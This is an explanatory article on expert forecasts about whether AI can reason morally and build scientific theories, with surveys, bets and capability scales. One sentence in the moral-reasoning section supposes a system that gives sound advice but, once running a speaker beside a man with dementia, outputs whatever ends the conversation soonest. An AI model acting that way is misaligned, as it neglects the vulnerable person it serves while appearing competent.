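# Expert forecasts of AI moral reasoning and scientific theory building, and how to test such claims

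## What moral reasoning and theory building mean, and what would count as each

Researchers who want to know where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading often ask experts how likely it is that machines will be able to do a particular thing by a given year, or in which year they will first do it. An expert forecast is the probability or date given by someone whose work bears on the question. When many experts answer, researchers usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Experts have made such forecasts about two capabilities that are unusually hard to define: reasoning well about right and wrong, and producing new scientific theories.

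Checking a forecast is easy when the task has an answer key. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, has official solutions and a points scheme, which leave little room for dispute about a result. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems reached gold-medal level there in 2025. Moral questions have no such scheme. Thoughtful people disagree about many of them, and even a view that nearly everyone shares may be wrong, as the views of free people in slave-owning societies often were about slavery. A new scientific theory has no answer key either, because nobody knows the answer in advance. Its worth becomes clear slowly, through experiments that other people think of later.

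Two experts can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether a forecast event has happened, because "moral reasoning" and "scientific theory" are each used for very different achievements. To settle the disagreement, they need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Nobody can write those rules without first specifying which achievement each term refers to.

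### Six claims about moral reasoning

A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or permissible. Moral reasoning is reaching such a verdict by identifying and weighing the considerations that bear on it, so a lucky guess is a judgment without reasoning. Moral competence is a stronger term that means reliably making appropriate moral judgments because of the morally relevant considerations.

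A man with dementia asks his daughter every morning where his wife is. His wife died two years ago. If the daughter tells him, he hears it as news and grieves, and by lunchtime he has forgotten. May she say that his wife has gone to the shops? Someone who claims that an AI system can handle this question might mean any of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Predicting people's verdicts. The system estimates that, say, seven adults in ten would permit the lie. A pollster can check the estimate, and the system could get it right while having nothing to offer on whether the lie is permissible.
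2. Giving acceptable verdicts. The daughter asks for advice, the system answers that she may tell the kinder story or change the subject, and most people who read the answer find it sensible.
3. Giving good reasons. The system adds that the truth hurts him afresh each time and leaves him with nothing he can keep, and that it would matter if he had once asked his family never to lie to him.
4. Being right for the right reasons. Now alter the case. If the father's memory is sound and he is asking for the first time, the verdict ought to flip. If the daughter writes clumsily, or the family lives in a different town, it ought to stay put. A system with moral competence handles both sorts of change, over many cases.
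5. Improving on human moral thought. The system picks out something about such lies that nurses, families and philosophers have all missed, and on reflection they come to agree.
6. Acting on its judgment. The system runs the speaker beside the father's bed, and this time he puts the question to the speaker.

Evidence that a system can predict people's moral judgments may not be evidence that it can make sound ones itself. A system with perfect predictions of respectable opinion in a slave-trading port in 1750 would presumably have predicted that most people saw little wrong with the trade. If it had based its own moral judgment on that prediction, it would have been wrong about the slave trade because it was right about public opinion.

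A good explanation alone can't show that a language model reached its verdict for the right reasons. The model's training text contains many discussions of honesty and illness, so it can write a fitting paragraph about them whatever process produced the verdict. People also make up their minds first and find their reasons later, so it would be unfair to fault only machines for this. Moral Turing tests, in which judges compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, provide evidence about whether the machine gives acceptable verdicts and good reasons, but not about whether it reached those verdicts for the right reasons.

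The claim that a system improves on human moral thought is the hardest to check, because outside observers can't tell whether a conclusion that departs from what nearly everyone believes is an insight or a blunder. Acting on one's judgment is somewhat separate from the other claims, since a system could give impeccable advice and then, when put in charge of the speaker, output whatever ends the conversation soonest. A system could also behave decently for years without improving on anyone's ethics.

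### Laws, theorems and theories

Claims about science also range from modest to ambitious, and the study of the planets supplies examples for most of them. The most modest claim is that an AI can fit a law to data. A law, in this sense, is a regularity in nature stated compactly, often as an equation. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published one that he had found in decades of astronomical records: the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 141, the square root of 141 is about 11.9, and Jupiter does take about 11.9 years to go round. The law is exact enough to be useful, but it does not explain why it holds.

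Proposing a hypothesis is a different skill. A hypothesis is a conjecture about a particular matter that further evidence could refute. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (2025) gives an example from James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University. Zou's group gave a system built on language models a published paper and the accompanying genetic data. The system proposed that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell as they die, an idea not explored in the paper. The idea is new and testable, and it concerns one kind of cell in one disease.

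A theorem is a statement that follows by logic alone from stated assumptions. Machines have been proving theorems since the 1950s, when the Logic Theorist program generated proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if". According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, some of its proofs were more elegant than those of leading mathematicians. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for generations. Proof is the only achievement here with something close to an answer key, because a computer can check every step. But experiments cannot confirm or refute a theorem, and a flawless proof does not show that its assumptions describe anything in nature, so even a series of famous proofs does not settle a forecast about scientific theories.

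A scientific theory is a connected set of concepts and principles that explains a range of phenomena and predicts new ones. Isaac Newton's, of 1687, shows what this adds to Kepler's law. Newton supposed that every mass pulls on every other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance, and that a force changes a body's motion in proportion to the force and in inverse proportion to the body's mass. Take the simple case of a circular orbit. A planet of mass m, at distance r from the Sun, with a year of length P, needs an inward force of 4π²mr/P² to keep it on its circle. The Sun, of mass M, supplies a pull of GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. Set the two equal, cancel m, and the result is

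P² = (4π²/GM) × r³

This is Kepler's law, and its constant now has a meaning because it depends on the mass of the Sun. Jupiter's moons should therefore follow the same pattern with a different constant. They do, and astronomers can use that constant to calculate Jupiter's mass. The same few principles account for the tides and the fall of a stone. They also show that Kepler was slightly off, because planets pull on one another and so no orbit is a perfect ellipse. Kepler's equation contained none of this, and a machine can predict orbits well without it. In a study described by Scientific American, an AI model could predict how a planet circles a star but could not reproduce the physical laws behind the motion.

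Changing a field's basic concepts goes further still. In the derivation above, the planet's mass cancels because the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, a coincidence that Newton's theory doesn't explain. Albert Einstein started from this coincidence. In general relativity, which he completed in 1915, gravity is the curving of space and time by matter rather than a force, and a planet follows the straightest path the curvature allows. The closest point of Mercury's orbit moves forward by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could account for, and Einstein's equations gave this figure without any adjustment. A physicist could not have reached general relativity by fitting Newton's equations more carefully, because the concept of gravity itself had to change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein test" based on this example,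 in which a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 must find general relativity.

Philosophers disagree about how science makes such changes. Hiroaki Kitano, the biologist who runs Sony AI, reviews the main positions in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021). Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could refute, but that the invention of ideas follows no particular logic. Thomas Kuhn described science as moving between paradigms, whole bodies of knowledge that have no common measure and that scientists must exchange all at once. Imre Lakatos looked for a middle way, in which research programmes protect a hard core and let the outlying theories change. Paul Feyerabend denied that science has rules of method at all. If Kuhn is right that rival paradigms share no common measure, a panel of established scientists may be poorly placed to recognise a new one in the year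 it appears, which is usually when a forecast question falls due.

### Four things a claim has to fix

Even for a specific achievement from these lists, the claim "AI can do it" is too vague to test unless it also states which people the AI must match, how reliably, with how much human help, and who decides whether it has succeeded.

How hard it is for AI to match humans at moral reasoning or theory building depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Most working scientists never build a theory, so "as good as a typical scientist at building theories" is a very low standard, while "as good as Einstein" is one that almost no human has ever met. In ethics, the comparison could be with the average adult, a trained ethicist or a wise friend. A system could beat the average adult at giving reasons and still fall well short of a wise friend who knows the family involved.

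A system could succeed often enough to be valuable for theory building but still be too unreliable for moral reasoning. If it produces a thousand bad theories and one good one, science gains as long as experiments can identify the good one without using too many resources. But if a system gives moral advice in a million conversations a day and goes badly wrong in one of every thousand, it harms or misleads a thousand people each day.

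Measured reliability also depends a good deal on how much work is being measured. Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested 57 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Scientific American, the agents fully completed individual science-related tasks about 70% of the time, but only about 1% of the time when they had to come up with an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report. Those are 2025 figures, and newer agents do better. Compounding failures can explain the gap. If each step succeeds 70% of the time and the steps fail independently, a thirteen-step project succeeds about 1% of the time.

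Human help is easy to overlook because so much of it happens before the AI starts or after it stops, when people choose the question, gather the data and discard outputs that make no sense. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the research lab FutureHouse, divides AI in science into stages by how much of this work people still do. At first AI assists with tasks that scientists assign. Later it develops and evaluates its own hypotheses from the literature and data, and finally it asks its own questions and performs its own experiments. People also help AI with moral reasoning, though this gets less attention. The daughter who types out her dilemma has already recognized it and picked out the facts that create it. Answering her well doesn't show whether the system would have noticed the problem unprompted while arranging her father's breakfast.

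The Nobel laureate Stefan Hell argues in Times Higher Education's *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* that a person will still have to understand when an AI system is right, confirm the finding in the laboratory and convince the world of its importance. If Hell is right, human judgment is part of what makes something a discovery, and a claim of success also has to name the people whose judgment counts. For moral advice, the judges might be philosophers, a sample of the public, or those who have to live with the result, and these groups will not always agree.

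### The OECD's capability scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to try to settle such matters for AI as a whole. The nine scales include language, creativity, problem solving and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*.

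The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. Three of the scales bear most closely on moral reasoning and theory building.

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Systems behind the rating | What level 5 describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's program for board games | Work on a par with world-class creators, including new aesthetics or paradigms |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and logic solvers | Messy real-world problems that span several fields and involve social complexity |
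| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Complex trade-offs between goals, resources and skills, with accurate self-assessment |

These ratings are for the best system of any type, so they can mislead a reader who has chatbots in mind. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gave language models only a 2 for creativity because they could not produce work substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that they got a 1 for problem solving because they were brittle and made things up.

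Ethical reasoning does appear in the OECD's full scales, as early as level 3 of problem solving. That level includes "moral reasoning" and making ethical decisions, alongside identifying emotions in a conversation, provided the problems are "directly described", as when the daughter types out her dilemma. At level 5 of the same scale, systems "navigate ethical challenges" during long relationships and live interactions, where nobody has set out the problem for them. Level 5 of robotic intelligence covers acting on a judgment, since robots there refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines. No level requires a system to reach the right answer for the right reasons. Improving on human moral thought falls outside the scales because they stop at human ability, although the OECD says later versions may go beyond it.

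None of the scales includes new scientific theories at any level. Level 5 of the creativity scale comes closest because it uses the word "paradigms", but its examples are a fashion style that dominates the market, an internationally bestselling autobiography and a technology that disrupts an industry. A forecast that AI will reach this level could in principle come true through fashion design alone. Level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory includes performing scientific research, along with making public policy and arguing legal cases, but most scientific research doesn't involve building theories.

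The OECD specifies the four things a claim has to fix better than most, but leaves some gaps. Its comparison group changes. A system at level 4 of creativity matches the general population and one at level 5 matches the world's best creators, and the OECD acknowledges that some scales use average people as the yardstick and others use experts. Its reliability rule is sensible, requiring a system to show the abilities at a level consistently. However, the overview requires "most aspects" of a level, while the chapter on method describes a rating as covering all of them, and this difference could decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The scales address human help mainly by specifying who identifies the problem. At the lower levels of problem solving, someone gives the system a problem already stated, and from level 4 the system has to identify it. The OECD judges systems by tests where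 they exist and by expert judgment where they do not. It found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity, so that rating rests largely on expert judgment.

The ratings are out of date. The experts considered an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but left its successors to the next edition. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. In February of that year, Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, still used the 2024 ratings, and in June the page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project showed no revised ones. By then, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* had stated that AI systems surpass experts in certain domains. A score of 1 for language models in problem solving is no longer credible. The scale for metacognition and critical thinking is also out of date. Its example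 task for level 5, the highest, is to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and email it to someone called Jason, which AI agents now do routinely.

This evidence does not show that AI has reached every level above 3, though. Among the advances of 2025, Hobbs and colleagues list the Olympiad gold medal, scores above those of human experts on a test of PhD-level science questions, and a study of office tasks from 44 occupations in which graders rated the AI's work as good as a professional's or better 47.6% of the time. In each case, someone else had specified the task. Olympiad problems are also written in standard mathematical terms, which fits the OECD's description of level 2 problem solving. These advances show that language models have climbed a long way up the lower part of the scale, but they are much weaker evidence that the models can find problems themselves, which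 both the upper levels and theory building require.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano's own proposal centres on finding the problem. In 2016, in what he called the Nobel Turing Challenge, he challenged researchers to build, by 2050, an AI system that does research "fully or highly autonomously" and makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, explains in Scientific American that such a system decides which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse, from beginning to end. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, took up the challenge with a more explicit standard. The University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024) quotes this standard, which is that the machine's work should be comparable, and possibly superior, to that of the best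 human scientists.

This is a much more precise target than the OECD's scales. It compares the system with the very best scientists, and a single discovery is enough. The limit on human help is strict, though "highly" leaves room to argue about how many interventions are too many. Coscientist, a system from Carnegie Mellon University that plans chemical reactions and carries them out with robotic equipment, does much of the laboratory work, but it does not choose the questions when it runs reactions its makers set for it. There is also a scientific reason to require the whole cycle. Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, told Times Higher Education that big discoveries come when an experiment turns up something unexpected. A system that joins the work only after people have picked the question and tidied the data is less likely to encounter the unexpected result.

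The judge is the weaker part of the design. Only living people and organisations can receive a Nobel prize, so someone has to decide whether a machine's discovery would have deserved one. The 2024 prizes offer no precedent, because they honoured people for laying the foundations of neural networks and building AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, rather than for a discovery a machine made by itself. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a rich impact and lead to further understanding, but reasonable experts could disagree about whether a given paper meets those criteria.

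A prize is also an imperfect guide to theory building. Rodriques thinks breakthroughs are most likely in materials science or in treatments for diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. A drug that halted Alzheimer's would deserve a major prize, but its discoverer might need no more theory than a good hypothesis about one protein. A major theory can also go without a prize. When Einstein received the physics prize for 1921, the committee singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of metal, and he never received one for general relativity.

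## What experts have forecast about AI building scientific theories

Since at least 2009, experts have forecast when AI will reach various scientific milestones, but very few of these forecasts are about new scientific theories. Most are about theorems. Some are about laws of nature or discoveries worth a Nobel prize, and several recent ones are about research on AI itself. Survey writers have a good reason to prefer theorems, since mathematicians can eventually agree on whether a proof works. But anyone who wants a forecast about theories has to judge how well forecasts about other achievements apply.

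### The 2009 poll and the ESPAI surveys

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They asked when AI would pass for human in conversation, match a third-grader, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass people altogether. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades. They disagreed sharply about the dates and even the order of these milestones, so they had no shared view on whether Nobel-quality science is harder for AI than matching a third-grader. The sample was small and self-selected, because few AI researchers then took AGI seriously enough to attend a conference about it.

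AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since run a much larger series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The first round, in 2016, drew 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the second, in 2022, drew 738. The 2023 round expanded to six publication venues and drew 2,778 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The questions barely changed between rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so we can reasonably compare the answers.

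The 2023 questionnaire included 39 tasks. Each respondent considered four, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. They gave each estimate as three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average probability reached 50%. This isn't quite a median forecast, because a few experts who think a task is nearly impossible pull the average down in every year.

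In the task closest to theory building, an AI explores a virtual world and must then "output the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form". A differential equation relates a quantity to its rate of change. The 2016 questionnaire gave the example of an AI that experiments with a ball in a game engine and arrives at Newton's laws of motion. In 2016 the researchers expected this in about 15 years, around 2031. In 2023 they expected it in 12 years, around 2035, which is four years later than the first forecast despite rapid progress in AI between the two.

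This achievement counts as finding laws on the science ladder, but it is a demanding case because the equations have to cover every motion in the virtual world rather than one regularity like Kepler's. It is still much easier than building a theory of nature, because the programmers have guaranteed that exact equations exist and the AI can throw the ball any number of times.

The other two relevant tasks are mathematical. One is to prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to do this in about 43 years (2059), and in 2023 they expected it in about 22 years (2045). The other is to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", which in 2023 they expected in 27 years (2050). No other task on the list had a later date. For comparison, they expected AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years.

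Some of these dates seem inconsistent with the same survey's headline result. Grace and colleagues also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, three years before the date for solving long-unsolved mathematics problems. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since nobody can rely on a human worker to solve such a problem either. But they suggest that the respondents did not have a very detailed picture of how AI would reach either point. Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

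AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, a little later than the previous year's estimate, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of the most famous of these problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

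### Company leaders and a bet

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates, usually in essays and interviews. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can, among other things, prove unsolved theorems. He thought such systems might let biology make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. New theories might well follow from this level of ability, but he did not give a date for one.

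Two months later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for deep learning, publicly bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and producing "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

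That wording describes a more ambitious achievement than anything in the surveys, because a paradigm-shifting discovery changes a field's basic concepts. But we can infer little from the bet about how likely either man thinks such a discovery is. Brundage can win if AI completes eight other tasks, so he can take the bet without expecting a Nobel-calibre machine by 2027.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. In a television interview that April, he predicted that systems able to come up with an important scientific conjecture, as well as solve one, were five to ten years away. He therefore expected the ability to pose important conjectures to take several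 times longer than the solution to a very hard problem. Posing a conjecture still falls short of building a theory, for which his Einstein test sets a higher bar.

OpenAI has published the most definite schedule. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. That October he announced internal goals of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November 2025 the company wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident that it would make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. OpenAI did not make clear what would count as either kind of discovery. Zou's hypothesis about dying immune cells, published before any of these statements, might already count as a very small one. OpenAI also did not say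 that AI would build a theory by any of these dates.

### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

The most careful forecasts about AI and science come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its organisers set out to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, and pay them $2,000 for a year of surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They also survey the public and superforecasters, people chosen for their highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

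The panel's second wave, on science, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives results for 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. There was no separate category for mathematicians or natural scientists, although a few respondents mentioned a background in those fields.

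The institute asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had recognised one solution since it chose the problems in 2000, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The answer is yes only if the Clay Institute reports that AI found a solution, or that people found it and testify to substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians from the relevant field decide whether the help was substantial by voting on whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI.

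The experts gave these probabilities:

| By the end of | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Top tenth begins at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

The abstract of the paper by Murphy and colleagues reports the median of 60% for 2040, but the spread of forecasts is more informative. A quarter of the experts thought AI would probably fail to contribute to even one of these problems in fifteen years, and another quarter thought it would be surprising if AI failed. With this much disagreement, few of the experts hold the median view. Expertise didn't seem to make much difference, since superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

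The forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's announcement, the Olympiad gold medals, and fast-rising scores on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored Hassabis or dismissed his remark as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and remain unsolved.

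The forecasts were also low because the Clay Institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after its publication, and Perelman waited more than seven. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, explains that a yes by the end of 2027 would require someone to publish the proof by the end of 2025 and the Clay Institute to approve it almost immediately. He therefore put 2027 at 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the expert median, and 80% for 2040.

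An expert who knew the two-year rule and still gave 10% for 2027 would have had to see at least a 10% chance of a published proof within about four months. It seems more likely that many panellists were forecasting when AI would find a proof, while others were forecasting when a committee would accept it. This makes the medians for 2027 and 2030 hard to interpret. By 2040 the delay matters much less, and the remaining differences between forecasts mostly reflect real disagreement about AI.

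Two more questions in the same wave concerned science. The median expert expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to engage with AI in 2030, up from about 3% in 2022. The median expert also expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 25% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while superforecasters put that share at 45%. Both forecasts could come true without any new theory, because the first is about how many scientists work with or on AI and the second is about useful molecules.

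Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, have answered variants of the Millennium question. In isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance as of November 2025. This forecast is about who will solve the next problem, not when, so it would have been low if they had expected human mathematicians to solve one soon. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from before 2030 to 2045.

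### Nobel dates and the forecasts of 2026

Several researchers have given dates for a Nobel-worthy discovery by AI. Sam Rodriques of FutureHouse told Scientific American in October 2025 that he expected one "by 2030 at the latest". Ross King, a University of Cambridge researcher who helps organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, thought AI would almost certainly become good enough, but was unsure whether this would take 10 years or 50. Kitano's date of 2050 is the deadline for that challenge, not his median forecast. Rodriques and King both work on automating science, so they know the technology well, but they had also already decided that the project was worth a career.

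None of these dates is specifically for a theory. Rodriques's 2030 date was for materials and medicines, which are two rungs below Einstein-level theories on the ladder.

LEAP has continued through 2026 without asking about theories directly. In the eighth wave, conducted in April and May, the organisers asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. Theoretical physics is a mainly non-physical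 occupation, so AGI would have to outperform strong theorists on at least 90% of these tasks. But theorists spend most of their week calculating, reading, teaching and refereeing, so a system could meet that threshold without outperforming them at inventing theories.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction. The median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many panellists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be the main reason for fewer deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from the people who need them.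 A forecast about the benefits of science can therefore depend little on what AI discovers.

The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters moved their dates earlier mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about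 twice the historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

This forecast is about research on AI, where an experiment is a computer run and its result is often a score. Lifland and colleagues also make a broader forecast, giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI could presumably build theories at least as well as the best living scientists, unless theory building is one of the few exceptions that "virtually" allows. This implication is the nearest thing to a high-probability forecast of machine-made theories. Lifland and colleagues support the broader forecast by extrapolating measures of AI research, with no evidence from physics or biology.

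In a November 2026 survey, OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). This is a very low bar, because a chemist who expects AI to save her one month over the decade would count toward the 97.6%.

The table sets out the main forecasts by date. Where respondents gave a number of years, it shows the year that results.

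| Date | Who | Event | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Nobel-quality science | Sharp disagreement | Discoveries |
| 2016 | ESPAI, 352 researchers | Equations of a virtual world; publishable theorems | 2031; 2059 | Laws; theorems |
| 2023 | ESPAI, 2,778 researchers | The same two, and long-unsolved mathematics | 2035; 2045; 2050 | Laws; theorems |
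| Oct 2024 | Amodei | AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields | Possibly 2026 | General ability |
| Dec 2024 | ESPAI, over 1,000 researchers | Long-unsolved mathematics | About 2054 | Theorems |
| Dec 2024 | Marcus and Brundage | Ten tasks, one a "paradigm-shifting" discovery | Bet on eight by the end of 2027 | Discoveries, possibly theories |
| Jan 2025 | Hassabis | A Millennium Prize Problem | 12 to 18 months | Theorems |
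| Apr 2025 | Hassabis | AI that poses important conjectures | 5 to 10 years | Hypotheses |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | LEAP, 277 experts | A Millennium Prize Problem, with AI's help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Theorems |
| Oct 2025 | Rodriques; King | Nobel-worthy discovery | By 2030; 10 to 50 years | Discoveries |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI | "Very small", then "more significant" discoveries | 2026; 2028 and beyond | Discoveries |
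| Apr–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | General ability |
| Nov 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | AI research |

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's success in mathematics indicates how it will do in the rest of science. The optimists on the LEAP panel stressed that mathematics has a clear structure and that a computer can verify a proof. Automatic verification is useful for training as well as for judging results. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a problem many times and strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, which requires an automatic way to tell success from failure. A program such as Lean, which checks proofs line by line, does this for theorems using very few resources, but nobody has an equivalent program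 for theories of dark matter.

One of the pessimists argued that, in mathematics, training a model to surpass experts may be a different kind of problem from training it to match them, because someone has to devise the problems and the rewards. Another panellist expected superhuman performance in "formal closed-system domains like math" but doubted that AI would learn to reason well about the messy open world without new architectures. Todd, who was also on the panel, had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and partly for that reason gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

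The proofs of 2026 greatly weaken the first and third of these doubts, but the second much less. Still, mathematics and scientific theory building differ less sharply than pessimists sometimes claim. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit at his desk, using an anomaly that astronomers had measured decades earlier. A developer could likewise reward a model for theories that explain many known anomalies with few assumptions. But a great many wrong theories can do this too, and it usually takes new observations to rule them out.

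### Whether current systems can form new concepts

Experts also disagree about whether gradual improvements to language models will be enough. Most LEAP forecasters who gave high probabilities thought they would be, especially with proof checkers and human collaborators. Those who gave low probabilities often thought "entirely new architectures" were needed, and several mentioned neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. They described the Millennium problems as requiring new concepts, and thought a system trained to match patterns in existing work would not produce any.

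Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2025, in reply to Amodei's essay. Wolf had been an excellent student and was dismayed to find himself a mediocre researcher. He explained that research rewards people who doubt the textbook. Developers train and test language models on questions that already have answers, so in his view they are producing superb students who will agree with the textbook. To make a discovery like Copernicus's, an AI would have to contradict its training data. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued similarly in late 2025 that today's AI could not derive Newton's laws even if it had all the modern data on the movements of the planets, which is far more than Newton had.

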